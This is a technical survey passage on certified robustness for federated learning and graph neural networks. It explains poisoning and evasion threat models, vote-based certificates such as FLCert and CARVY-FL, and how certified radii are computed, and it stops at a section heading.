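# Certified robustness for federated learning and graph neural networks

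## Federated learning, graph neural networks and what a certificate promises

Research on certified robustness proves limits on what an attacker can do to a machine learning model. A classifier, which assigns one of several labels to an input, may do well on ordinary data and still change its answer when someone slightly alters the input or tampers with its training data. The evidence for most early defences came from tests against attacks known at the time, and stronger attacks later broke many of these defences, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack, known or unknown, can change a given prediction while staying within a stated budget, which is the limit on what the attacker may change.

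Such proofs are difficult to obtain for federated learning and graph neural networks. In federated learning, many parties train one model together, and nobody can inspect the data each of them holds. A graph neural network classifies records that link to one another, so an attacker can influence the label of one record by editing another.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning for data such as the text people type on their phones. The data stays on each device, called a client, and a central server coordinates the training. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples, and $F_k(w)$ is the average error on those examples of a model with parameters $w$. With $K$ clients and $n$ examples overall, the aim is to find the $w$ that minimises

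$$f(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}F_k(w).$$

In round $t$ the server picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends them the current global model $w_t$. Each of them starts from $w_t$ and makes one or more passes over its own data in small batches. After every batch $b$ it takes a step $w \leftarrow w-\eta\nabla\ell(w;b)$, where $\ell$ is the error on the batch and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The client then returns its locally trained parameters $w_{t+1}^k$, and the server averages what it receives, giving clients with more data more weight:

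$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{\sum_{j\in S_t}n_j}\,w_{t+1}^k .$$

The pseudocode of McMahan and colleagues divides by $n$, the total size of all clients' data, which gives a proper average only if every client takes part. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), a later system design, divides by the total weight of the clients that reported, as the formula here does. That system also selects 1.3 times as many clients as it needs and continues once enough of them have reported.

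It makes no difference to the result if each client sends only its update, $w_{t+1}^k-w_t$, and the server adds the weighted mean of the updates to $w_t$. Written this way, the weakness is easy to see. Suppose 100 clients hold equal amounts of data, so that each update counts for one hundredth. A malicious client that wants to push the global model by some vector $v$ can send $100v$, and the average passes the push on in full. The server cannot simply discard unusual updates as hostile, either, because one person's data rarely resembles everyone else's and honest updates differ for that reason alone. (Robust aggregation rules do limit the pull of outlying updates, but a limit on how far the parameters move is not yet a statement about any predicted label.)

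### One layer of a graph convolutional network

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them. In Cora, a standard test dataset, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the edges are 5,429 citation links. Each node has a feature vector recording which words the paper contains, and the task is to sort the papers into seven subjects. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) trained its graph convolutional network (GCN) on Cora with only 20 labelled papers per subject. This GCN remains the usual base model in work on certificates.

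Let $H^{(l)}$ be the matrix whose row $i$ describes node $i$ at layer $l$, with the raw features as $H^{(0)}$. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\!\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right).$$

Here $\tilde A=A+I$ is the adjacency matrix (1 where two nodes share an edge, 0 elsewhere) with a link from every node to itself, and $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of the resulting node degrees. $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights that the network learns, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as $\max(0,\cdot)$. For a single node the formula reads

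$$h_i^{(l+1)}=\sigma\!\left(\sum_{j\in N(i)\cup\{i\}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\tilde d_j}}\;h_j^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right),$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$ and $\tilde d_i$ is its degree, counting the self-link. Each neighbour sends its current description, the node adds up these messages together with its own, and the square root keeps nodes with many links from swamping the sum. This is message passing.

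If an attacker edits the features of one paper, the first layer spreads the change to every paper linked to it, and the second layer spreads it to their neighbours. A network with $k$ layers therefore spreads a local change to every node within $k$ steps. Adding an edge lets two nodes exchange messages, but it also raises both their degrees, which rescales every message they were already sending and receiving.

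The GCN returns one output per node, as node classification requires. Graph classification assigns a single label to a whole graph, such as a molecule, so the model also needs a pooling step that merges the node outputs into one, as *Exploiting Contextual Information with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes. This difference affects certificates because editing one graph can change many predictions at once in node classification, but only one in graph classification, where each graph is a separate input.

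### What the attacker controls

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model but not the model itself. Against a model trained with federated learning, the attacker might alter the pixels of an image, just as they would against a model trained any other way. For a graph neural network, the input is the graph. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) gives the example of a fake-news detector on a social network, which people can try to evade by adding or dropping connections or by rewording the article.

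A poisoning attack happens earlier, during training. In the federated setting, the attacker controls some malicious clients, which may be genuine devices or fake ones. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that one powerful computer can simulate many fake phones. A malicious client can corrupt its local data and then train as instructed, or it can skip training and send any vector the attacker chooses. The second option covers the first, because the server receives only the vector. Certificates for centralised training often limit the number of poisoned examples, but federated budgets usually count malicious clients, because a single one can send an arbitrary vector or poison any number of its own examples.

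Poisoning a graph means changing its labels, edges, features or nodes before the model trains. In the most common benchmark for node classification, the model trains on a graph with some nodes labeled and then labels the remaining nodes of the same graph, so a poisoned edge is still there when the model makes its predictions.

Some poisoning attacks aim to make the model fail as often as possible, while others target particular inputs. A backdoor attack is of the second kind. The attacker must poison training so that the model learns to assign a chosen label to inputs containing a trigger pattern, and later place that pattern in a test input. In an example that Cao and colleagues take from earlier work, malicious clients relabel striped cars as birds in their local data and scale up their model updates. The resulting global model labels striped cars as birds but still classifies other cars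 correctly.

### The formal definition

Write $g(x)$ for the model's prediction on input $x$, and $\mathcal B_r(x)$ for the set of all inputs within distance $r$ of $x$. A certificate against evasion with radius $r$ is a proof that

$$g(\tilde x)=g(x)\quad\text{for every }\tilde x\in\mathcal B_r(x).$$

Against poisoning, the thing that varies is the training set. If $g_D(x)$ is the prediction of the model trained on $D$, the certificate proves that

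$$g_{\tilde D}(x)=g_D(x)\quad\text{for every }\tilde D\text{ with } d(D,\tilde D)\le r,$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two training sets are. In federated learning $D$ becomes the set of clients and $d$ the number of them that turn malicious. The definition mentions no attack algorithm. It quantifies over everything inside the budget, and that is the whole difference from a test.

A backdoor attack alters both the training set and the test input. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, treat the two as one joint input and set separate limits on the number of poisoned examples, the change to each one's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. They then seek the whole region of limits under which the prediction holds. This region is more informative than a single radius because a model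 may withstand many slightly altered examples, or a few heavily altered ones, but not many heavily altered ones.

The certified radius of a prediction, which Cao and colleagues call the certified security level, is the largest $r$ for which its certificate holds. It can differ for each test input. Levine and Feizi (2020) note in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that older work on poisoning often used a similar name for a different guarantee, a lower bound on average accuracy that assumes test data and clean training data come from the same distribution. Such a bound does not guarantee the prediction for any particular input.

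Certified accuracy at $r$ is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, choosing the best model for each radius. The radius is measured as the Euclidean length of the change to the image; a length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full range of 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. Certifying larger radii reduced ordinary accuracy, from 67% for the model chosen at radius 0.5 to 44% for the one chosen at 3.0.

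What the radius counts depends on the setting:

| What the attacker changes | What the radius counts | When the change happens |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in federated learning | Malicious clients, each free to send anything | During training |
| Graph structure | Edges added or deleted | Before training or at prediction |
| Injected nodes | New nodes that the attacker attaches to the graph | Before training or at prediction |
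| Features | Entries changed, or distance between the old and new feature vectors | Before training or at prediction |
| Labels | Training labels changed | Before training |
| Backdoor trigger | Size of the change to the test input, next to a limit on the poisoned training data | Both |

Two certificates with the same number can give different protection, because papers count changes differently. Levine and Feizi measure the distance between two training sets by the samples that appear in only one of them, so an altered sample counts twice, once as a deletion and once as an insertion. When they restrict the attacker to flipping labels, a flipped label counts once. Bojchevski and colleagues set separate limits for added and deleted edges, which makes sense on sparse graphs, where there are far more places to add an edge than edges to delete. Their limits apply to the whole graph. Other researchers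 also cap the changes at each node, and a certificate with that extra cap rules out fewer attacks.

### Counting votes and sampling them

Many certificates start from a vote among predictions. These may come from models trained by separate groups of clients, or from one model run on many noisy copies of the same input (randomized smoothing). The winning label's lead determines the radius. If the votes are few enough to count in full, the certificate is deterministic, meaning it holds with certainty. This requires training to be exactly repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the training samples and fix the random seed before training each model.

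But noise can take infinitely many values, and clients can form too many groups to train a model on each. In those cases, one estimates the full vote from a sample, and the certificate becomes probabilistic, meaning it may be wrong with a small probability $\alpha$ that the user chooses. Cao and colleagues offer both a deterministic and a probabilistic version of their method.

The standard estimate is the Clopper–Pearson bound. Let $p$ be the true share of all possible votes that go to label $y$, and suppose $N_y$ out of $N$ sampled votes went to it. The bound is a number $\underline p$ that exceeds the true $p$ with probability at most $\alpha$:

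$$\underline p=\mathcal B(\alpha;\,N_y,\,N-N_y+1),$$

the $\alpha$-quantile of a beta distribution with those two parameters. When the sampled votes are unanimous it reduces to something one can derive in a line. Say that 10,000 votes out of 10,000 agree, and $\alpha=0.001$. If the true share were $p$, a unanimous sample would turn up with probability $p^{10000}$. For every $p$ below $0.001^{1/10000}\approx 0.9993$ that probability is less than 0.001, so one rules those values out and certifies with 0.9993. A unanimous sample of only 100 votes gives 0.933, and 9,000 agreeing votes out of 10,000 give about 0.89.

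The bound never reaches 1, which limits the radius that can be certified. A base model that returns the same label for every input has an infinite true radius, but with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula of Cohen and colleagues certifies a radius of only about $3.2\sigma$ from 10,000 votes and about $3.8\sigma$ from 100,000. Certifying a large radius therefore takes many runs of the model, and Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, gives 100,000 per certified input as the usual number. Voráček's alternative samples only until it is clear whether the input is robust at the radius of interest, with the same statistical guarantee. A randomised form of the Clopper–Pearson interval also yields strictly stronger certificates.

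The error rate $\alpha$ limits the probability that random sampling puts $\underline p$ above the true share. If $\underline p$ is not above the true share, every attack within the radius fails, however many the attacker tries, so the error rate is not the chance that an attack succeeds. Errors do add up across inputs. At $\alpha=0.001$ per input, a test set of 10,000 inputs could contain around ten false certificates. Cao and colleagues divide $\alpha$ by the number of test inputs, which keeps the probability of even one false certificate in the whole set below $\alpha$.

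The certificate applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise, but a deployed classifier has to estimate that vote from fresh samples for each input, and it abstains when the result is too close. On unattacked ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained 12% of the time with 100 votes and 1% of the time with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius cannot change the winner of the ideal vote, but can bring the vote close enough to a tie that the classifier often abstains.

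### Sound, exact and tight

A certification method is sound if it never certifies a prediction that some attack within the budget can change. Every true certification method is sound, at least up to $\alpha$. An exact, or complete, method also certifies every prediction that is robust. Most methods are conservative, meaning that they sometimes fail to certify a prediction that no attack within the budget could change. Exact methods are hard to scale. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method for evasion had scaled past networks of about 100,000 activations. For poisoning, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a sound and complete method for standard training procedures. The paper also notes that an earlier exact certificate for poisoned labels on graphs is exact only for infinitely wide networks, which are an idealisation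 of the networks used in practice.

Tightness is a weaker property than exactness. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change larger than their radius, some base model with the same vote shares has a prediction that flips, so the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius. Cao and colleagues proved the counterpart for malicious clients: with one more than the certified number, some training algorithm consistent with the same votes produces a different label or a tie. In both theorems, the model that fails is a worst case built for the proof. The model actually in use may withstand far more than a tight certificate guarantees.

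A certificate gives a lower bound on robustness, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. If a node has a certificate for three edges and somebody finds seven edge changes that flip its label, the smallest successful attack needs between four and seven changes. Over a test set, certified accuracy likewise can never exceed the accuracy under any particular attack of the same size. Stronger attacks give tighter upper bounds. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, built an attack against a single GCN, applied it to their ensemble of 800 models, and found that it barely lowered the accuracy. They do not conclude that the ensemble is that robust, because the attack was not designed for ensembles and no such attacks exist yet.

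None of these properties guarantees that a prediction is correct. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) gives the example of a learner that ignores its training data and always answers "negative". Poisoning cannot change its predictions, so they all have certificates of unlimited radius. The paper proposes a stronger guarantee, that the label is correct as long as the attacker corrupted at most a given fraction of the data. This guarantee assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to a known class of rules, which is a strong assumption for images or social networks. Certified accuracy is a more modest solution that counts a certified prediction only if it is correct, but calculating it requires the true labels, so it measures performance on a test set and cannot show whether the prediction for a new input is correct.

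A graph classifier that uses only a node's features is a less artificial version of the learner that ignores its data, and it has an unlimited radius against changes to edges. Gosch and colleagues measured an accuracy of 74.0% for such a baseline on the citation dataset Cora-ML, against 78.8% for an undefended GCN. On CiteSeer, another citation dataset, the baseline was more accurate, at 70.4% against 67.5%. A certificate against edge changes is useful only where its certified accuracy exceeds the baseline's accuracy, and there can be little room for that.

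### Certifying from data that may already be poisoned

In experiments, researchers train on clean data, compute the radius and conclude that an attacker with a smaller budget would not have changed the prediction. Somebody running a real system has no clean copy of the data and wants to know whether the model trained on the poisoned data classifies an input as the model trained on clean data would have, which is how *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) describes the goal.

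The same certificate applies when the training set may already be poisoned, because distance is symmetric. *Run-Off Election* (2023) makes this explicit by defining a certificate as a guarantee that two training sets give the same prediction whenever the distance between them is below the certified number, without specifying which set is clean. Suppose the operator holds a training set $U$ and computes a radius of 6 for some prediction. Every training set within distance 6 of $U$ leads to that prediction. If the attacker made at most six changes, the unknown clean set is one of these sets, so clean data would have produced the same prediction. The same reasoning applies to an evasion certificate for an input that may already be an adversarial example.

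The attacker can still reduce the radius that the operator computes. Suppose the largest radius for which the prediction holds is 10 on the clean data. After $a\le 10$ changes, the radius computed from the poisoned data is at least $10-a$ and may be exactly that. With four changes, the operator finds a radius of at least 6, which covers the attack. With seven changes, the prediction is still the same as on the clean data, but the operator may find a radius of only 3, which is too small to confirm this. To be sure of confirming a prediction after $a$ changes, the operator needs a clean radius of at least $2a$. The value of $a$ is always an assumption, because the operator cannot tell from the poisoned data how much of it the attacker changed.

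## Voting among models trained by separate groups of clients

Under plain averaging, one malicious client can push the global model wherever the attacker wants, so a certificate has to limit how many models that client can affect. In 2021, Cao, Jia and Gong did this with ensemble federated learning, which trains many global models, each on a small random group of clients, and has the models vote on every test input. FLCert, which Cao and colleagues published a year later, kept random groups as one variant and added another in which each client belongs to exactly one group. This section covers separate groups first because their proof is simpler.

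### Assigning the clients and training the models

The server hashes each client's ID with a fixed function that turns it into a random-looking number. The remainder after dividing this number by $G$, the number of groups, determines the client's group. Each group then trains its own global model by federated learning and exchanges nothing with the other groups. Any training algorithm works. To classify a test input, the server has all $G$ models label it and outputs the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, it outputs the one that comes earlier in a fixed order.

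A hash of each client's ID determines its group, so a malicious client cannot move an honest client to another group. Levine and Feizi used the same kind of vote for ordinary training data, with samples in place of clients. They require that a sample's hash depend on that sample alone, so that altering, adding or reordering other samples cannot move it to another partition.

Clients must also be unable to change their IDs. A client that changed its ID could move from one group to another, changing both. One malicious client could then affect two votes instead of one, just as an altered sample counts twice in Levine and Feizi's budget.

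The server also fixes the random seeds, because a group of honest clients must produce the same model whether or not another group contains an attacker. Training is easy to reproduce in a simulation. In a live system that continues as soon as enough phones have reported, the outcome of a round depends on which phones reported first, so a second run would not reproduce it.

### The radius for separate groups

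Let $n_y$ be the number of votes for the winning label $y$ when every client is honest, and $n_z$ the number for the runner-up $z$. Suppose $m$ clients become malicious. Each client belongs to one group, so at most $m$ groups contain a malicious client, and every other group trains the same model as before. The proof assumes that the attacker controls the vote of every affected group. The attacker does the most damage by switching a group's vote from $y$ to $z$, which cuts the margin between them by two. After the attack, $y$ has at least $n_y-m$ votes and $z$ has at most $n_z+m$.

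If $y$ comes before $z$ in the fixed order, $y$ survives a tie and the prediction holds as long as $n_y-m\ge n_z+m$. If $z$ comes first, $y$ needs one vote more. Solving for $m$ gives the certified radius

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_y-n_z-\mathbb 1[z\text{ before }y]}{2}\right\rfloor ,$$

where the indicator $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. When several labels share second place, the one earliest in the order is the dangerous rival, so it should be the $z$ in the formula.

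Suppose 500 groups vote 450 to 50 for label $y$. The margin is 400, so the certified radius is 200 clients if $y$ wins ties, or 199 if it loses them. The certificate is deterministic because the server can count all 500 votes.

The same argument holds for any kind of model, provided that one unit of the attacker's budget can corrupt at most one vote, so it also works for graphs cut into parts. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) applies it to agents that learn by trial and error which action to take in each situation. The agents are grouped by hashed ID, each group trains one decision-making policy, and the policies vote on the action. The radius formula is the same. In the paper's example, six agents form three groups, and one agent in the third group is malicious. Two policies choose "up" and the poisoned one chooses "down", so "up" wins. If all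 three would have chosen "up" without the attack, the clean radius was one, which covers the attack. However, an operator who sees only the two-to-one vote computes a radius of zero and cannot confirm that the attack was covered.

Fang and colleagues' guarantee covers one situation at a time. A whole episode is safe only if the vote is certified in every situation the agent passes through, because changing one action changes the situations that follow.

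Some actions are continuous, such as how hard to push a cart, and then a majority rarely exists. In that case Fang and colleagues take the geometric median, the action with the smallest total distance to the actions that the policies propose. With $K$ groups and $m<K/2$ malicious agents, they prove that the chosen action moves by at most

$$\frac{2w(K-m)}{K-2m},$$

where $w$ is the largest distance, before the attack, between any policy's action and the median. This limits the damage without guaranteeing the same action. For five groups the limit is about $2.7w$ with one malicious agent and $6w$ with two.

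### Drawing the groups at random

In the other variant, each group is a random set of $k$ out of the $n$ clients, and groups may overlap. One malicious client now belongs to many groups, so counting one spoiled vote per client no longer works. But it is possible to count the groups that contain no malicious client at all. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible groups, and $\binom{n-m}{k}$ of them avoid all $m$ malicious clients. The share of possible groups that the attacker can reach is therefore

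$$q=1-\frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} .$$

Let $p_y$ be a lower bound on the share of all possible groups that vote for $y$, and $p_z$ an upper bound on the share that vote for any other single label. In the worst case the attacker moves a share $q$ of the votes from $y$ to $z$. The prediction survives if $p_y-q>p_z+q$, that is, if

$$p_y-p_z>2-2\,\frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

and the certified radius is the largest $m$ for which this holds.

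With 1,000 clients, groups of two, and bounds of 0.9 and 0.1, the gap of 0.8 means the prediction stays certified as long as fewer than 40% of the groups contain a malicious client. That share is 39.96% with 225 malicious clients and exceeds 40% with 226, so the radius is 225. The earlier example had the same split of the vote and, if each of its 500 groups held two clients, the same number of clients, yet its radius was only 200. The attacker needs about 40% of the votes in both cases, but with separate groups the proof has to allow for 200 malicious clients in 200 different groups. Among all possible pairs, some contain two malicious clients, and the attacker gains nothing from the second.

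Group size matters more than this difference. With the same bounds and groups of ten, the radius falls from 225 to 49 because a random group of ten is much more likely to include a malicious client.

Computing the exact shares is infeasible because each possible group would need its own federated training, and there are 499,500 possible pairs and about $2.6\times10^{23}$ possible groups of ten. The server instead trains models for a sample of groups and applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to their votes, which makes the certificate probabilistic. Each sampled vote requires a complete training run, whereas randomized smoothing of a trained model requires one pass through a network per vote.

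Samples of hundreds of votes are therefore more realistic than the 100,000 usual in smoothing, but the smaller sample reduces the radius. Suppose the server trains 500 models and wants a total error rate of 0.001 over 10,000 test inputs, which allows $10^{-7}$ per input. If all 500 models agree, the lower bound on $p_y$ is 0.968. With 1,000 clients and groups of two, the radius is then 270. A unanimous vote over all possible groups would give 292.

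With too few models, the random variant cannot certify any prediction. At the same error rate, 23 unanimous models give a lower bound below one half, so the bounds do not establish which label leads, and the server cannot certify the prediction against even zero malicious clients. Cao and colleagues' random variant failed for this reason on the datasets where they trained only a few groups. The variant with separate groups has no such minimum number of models because it does not need to estimate anything.

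### Why a tight bound can still be pessimistic

The bound of Cao and colleagues is tight, so no proof that uses only the votes can certify a larger radius. In outline, the counterexample just beyond the radius is a training algorithm under which every group containing a malicious client switches its vote from $y$ to $z$. Certifying a larger radius requires either more information about the models or a different way of voting.

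The certificate assumes that one malicious client controls its whole group, and this assumption could be improved. It is realistic under plain averaging, because one scaled-up update can set the result, but it may greatly overstate the attacker's power under a robust aggregation rule, such as taking the median of each parameter. In the experiments of Fang and colleagues, nine of the 30 agents are malicious by default, and the agents are split into five groups. With five votes, the theorem can cover at most two malicious agents, so it cannot account for the good results they report under attack when each group uses a robust rule.

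Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, measured how much such information helps when all the data is in one place and the attacker can only flip training labels. For every model $i$ and label $c$, they compute the smallest number of flips $\rho_i^c$ that makes the model vote for $c$, rather than assuming that one flip changes a model's vote. The certified radius is one less than the smallest total number of flips that changes enough votes to overturn the result. They prove that it is enough to find, for each rival label, the fewest flips that get it past the original winner, ignoring the other labels, and that this takes polynomial time.

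Suppose ten models vote eight to two, and the winner wins ties. An attacker has to change four votes to overturn the result, so the ordinary formula gives a radius of three. If changing each vote takes 30 flips, the true radius is 119. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used ten partitions and certified up to 26.5% more flips for the median test image than the ordinary bound does with 1,000 partitions.

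Their exact values of $\rho_i^c$ hold for infinitely wide networks, and a malicious client can do much more than flip labels. A federated version would need a proof that a group's vote stays the same when one or more of its members send arbitrary vectors. No useful proof of this kind is possible for plain averaging, so any gain would have to come from a different aggregation rule.

Changing the voting rule can also enlarge the radius. *Run-Off Election* uses two rounds. The two labels with the most votes advance to the second round, where every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher, even if its first choice was another label. Votes that a plain count would give to labels with little chance of winning can thus add to the winner's margin. On centralised data, this improved robustness considerably for larger budgets but slightly reduced accuracy on clean data in some cases. A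 federated server can get the same kind of scores from its group models, so the method should also work there.

### Certified accuracy and the size of the groups

In 2021, Cao, Jia and Gong reported a certified accuracy of 88% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 20 of 1,000 clients malicious. A year later, FLCert reached 81% with 100 of 1,000 clients malicious. It used 500 separate groups of about two clients each and trained one model per group. A prediction counts towards the 81% only if the correct label leads by about 200 votes, for example 350 to 150.

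MNIST is an easy task on which a model can learn a lot from little data, and certified robustness can be much lower on harder tasks. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 inserted or deleted training images, but the same figure was only nine for CIFAR-10 and 20 for a set of German traffic signs. These figures count training images rather than clients, so they are not comparable with those for FLCert, but the steep drop is still relevant. When each model needs more data, the server has to form fewer and larger groups, and the number of groups caps the radius. Even a unanimous vote of $G$ models certifies against at most $G/2$ malicious clients, so a single global model ($G=1$) has a radius of zero.

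Cao and colleagues found that certified accuracy also falls when clients hold different kinds of data. In *CARVY-FL*, Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case and varied the number of groups. They simulated 100 clients, split evenly into five types that each hold only two of the ten digits. They scored each method by the area under its curve of certified accuracy, in percent, against the number of malicious clients. A method that kept 90% up to nine malicious clients and fell to 0% at ten would score 855. The table below gives the scores on MNIST with 500 training images per client, with their own grouping method in the last column.

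| Groups | Clients per group, on average | Largest possible radius | Area, random grouping (FLCert) | Area, CARVY-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 47 | 47 |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 221 | 230 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 335 | 419 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 413 | 853 |
| 50 | 2 | 25 | 245 | 220 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 19 | 21 |

At first, more groups help because the attacker must overturn more votes. Beyond 20 groups, the models become too inaccurate. With 100 groups, each model is trained on data from a single client, which covers only two of the ten digits, so four fifths of the models cannot recognise the digit in a given test image.

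How much training each client does depends on the variant. With separate groups, each client trains only one model, so its workload is about the same as in ordinary federated learning with the same number of rounds. With random groups, a client helps train $Nk/n$ models on average, where $N$ is the number of groups drawn. For example, with 500 groups of ten drawn from 1,000 clients, each client helps train five models on average. In both variants, every prediction requires a pass through every model. With 500 groups, a phone that makes its own predictions would have to store 500 models and run all of them on each input. CRFL, which adds noise to the parameters during training, avoids training a separate model for each group.

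### Mixing different clients in every group

The figures for random grouping in the table are low because many groups have no examples of some digits. Among the 100 simulated clients, a random group of five contains no client of a given type about 32% of the time, and only about 4% of random groups contain all five types. For any digit, then, around six of the 20 groups have no examples, and their models will vote for another digit. If those six models agree, the vote is roughly 14 to 6 and the radius is at most four.

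Nakada and colleagues therefore try to put one client of each type into every group. The data never leaves the clients, so the server has to infer their types. It sends every client the same initial model, and each client trains it for one pass over its own data and returns the update. Clients with the same digits produce similar updates. The server compresses the updates to 20 dimensions and runs a clustering algorithm that also chooses the number of clusters. It then shuffles each cluster and assigns one client from each cluster to each group until none are left. The size of the largest cluster determines the number of groups, which is 20 when the clustering succeeds. Training within the groups and in the baselines uses SCAFFOLD, an algorithm that corrects for differences between the clients' data.

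With 50 training images per client on MNIST, accuracy without malicious clients was almost equal, at 90.2% for CARVY-FL and 89.7% for FLCert. CARVY-FL kept certified accuracy above 80% with up to five malicious clients, compared with two for FLCert, and above 20% with up to nine, compared with five for FLCert. Its results also varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, while FLCert's was around ten at four malicious clients. Grouping similar clients together, the opposite of CARVY-FL's policy, reached only 26.7% accuracy even without malicious clients. Nakada and colleagues claim that CARVY-FL tolerates nearly twice as many malicious clients as random grouping, and they also report fewer successful backdoors in tests with actual attacks.

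On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothes instead of digits, the advantage was similar but less stable. In one of the ten runs with 50 images per client and one of the ten with 500, the clustering merged different types and produced 25 groups. Certified accuracy dropped in those runs but stayed above FLCert's. Both datasets are simple, and five types of equal size with no overlap are the ideal case for distributing clients across groups in this way.

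### When malicious clients can influence the grouping

CARVY-FL groups clients by the updates they send. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may manipulate its update to influence which cluster it joins, which they call a disadvantage compared with random grouping. They compute certified accuracy by training with honest clients only and counting the test inputs on which the correct label leads by at least $2m$ votes, after adjusting for ties. In their view, this covers any placement of the attackers, because the bound already assumes that every malicious client is in a different group and turns a correct vote into a wrong one.

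That is true of the attackers' own positions. The bound is stricter than necessary on average with random grouping. When Nakada and colleagues assigned clients to 20 groups by hash, the ten malicious clients occupied 8.7 groups on average, while the certificate allows for ten. But the bound also assumes that all the other groups stay unchanged, which may not be true in CARVY-FL.

Suppose a malicious client that holds zeros and ones sends an update resembling those of clients with twos and threes. The client's own cluster shrinks to 19 clients and the other grows to 21. Dealing the clients out now produces 21 groups, one with a single member and another with no client that holds zeros and ones. The server also shuffles each cluster before dealing, so the changed membership can send honest clients to different groups. Those groups then train different models, and any number of votes may change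 although only one client is malicious. An attacker might do more damage with an update extreme enough to distort the compression or merge clusters of honest clients, since the size of the largest cluster determines the number of groups.

The certified figures for CARVY-FL therefore hold only if the grouping is fixed. They cover clients that behave honestly while the server forms the groups and turn malicious afterwards, such as a phone compromised during training. If malicious clients are present from the start, the certificate guarantees only that the prediction is the one these same groups would have produced if every member had trained honestly. That prediction may still differ from the one an honest grouping would have given. FLCert's certified accuracy does not depend on this condition, so the two methods' figures are not fully comparable.

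It is unknown how much an attacker could gain by distorting the groups. The runs in which clustering failed by accident suggest that a mild distortion only partly reduces certified accuracy, but an attacker would search for a more damaging one. The attack tests of Nakada and colleagues spread the malicious clients over as many groups as possible, which tests the vote but not the clustering step. To restore the full guarantee, a server could form diverse groups from information that it can verify without relying on the clients' updates, provided that no client affects which groups the others are placed in.

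## Voting among models that see separate parts of a graph

A vote can also protect a classifier whose data forms a single graph. The defender divides the graph into parts, rather than clients into groups, then makes one prediction from each part and takes the majority. If each change by the attacker reaches only a few parts, it can alter only a few votes. Dividing the graph at prediction time protects against evasion, and dividing it before training protects against poisoning.

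### Assigning edges, nodes and labels to parts

As with clients, a hash divides the items that the attacker might change into $k$ parts. For an edge, the input to the hash can be the IDs of the two nodes it joins, with the smaller ID first. Adding or deleting that edge then changes only one part.

Levine and Feizi proved their bound for images, which researchers usually treat as independent samples. The nodes of a graph are not independent. In a citation graph, for example, papers on the same subject tend to cite each other. Gosch and colleagues showed that the proof does not need independence. It depends only on the number of parts whose contents changed, because a model trained on an unchanged part makes the same predictions as before. As with clients, an item's assignment must not depend on any other item the attacker can change. Related nodes may cause several models to make the same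 mistake, which affects the winner's lead but not the validity of the proof.

Their generalized theorem splits the data $D$ into items known to be clean and items that may be poisoned. Every part contains all the clean items and its own share of the others. Let $y$ be the winning label, with $n_y$ votes. The prediction is the same for every poisoned dataset $\tilde D$ that satisfies

$$d_h\,d(D,\tilde D)\le\left\lfloor\frac{n_y-\max_{z\neq y}\left(n_z+\mathbb 1[z\text{ before }y]\right)}{2}\right\rfloor .$$

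The right-hand side is the number of corrupted votes the prediction withstands, and it is the same vote-margin bound as for separate groups of clients. The distance $d$ counts the attacker's changes, and the factor $d_h$ is the largest number of parts that one change can touch. In the earlier 450-to-50 vote, the prediction withstands 200 corrupted votes, which means 200 changes if each touches one part, but only 100 if each touches two.

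For edges and labels, Gosch and colleagues use a hash with $d_h=1$. Its input is the features of the labeled node, or of the two nodes that the edge joins. Adding or deleting an edge counts as one change, and moving an edge counts as two. This works only if the features are clean. An attacker who could edit the features of a node with 20 edges could move all 20 edges to other parts, affecting up to 40 parts.

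Other methods hash node IDs, so their guarantees hold only if the attacker cannot renumber the nodes. In some graphs built from computer programs, each node is a statement and the IDs follow the order of the statements. Inserting one statement at the top then shifts every ID and can reassign every edge.

### Dividing the graph at prediction time

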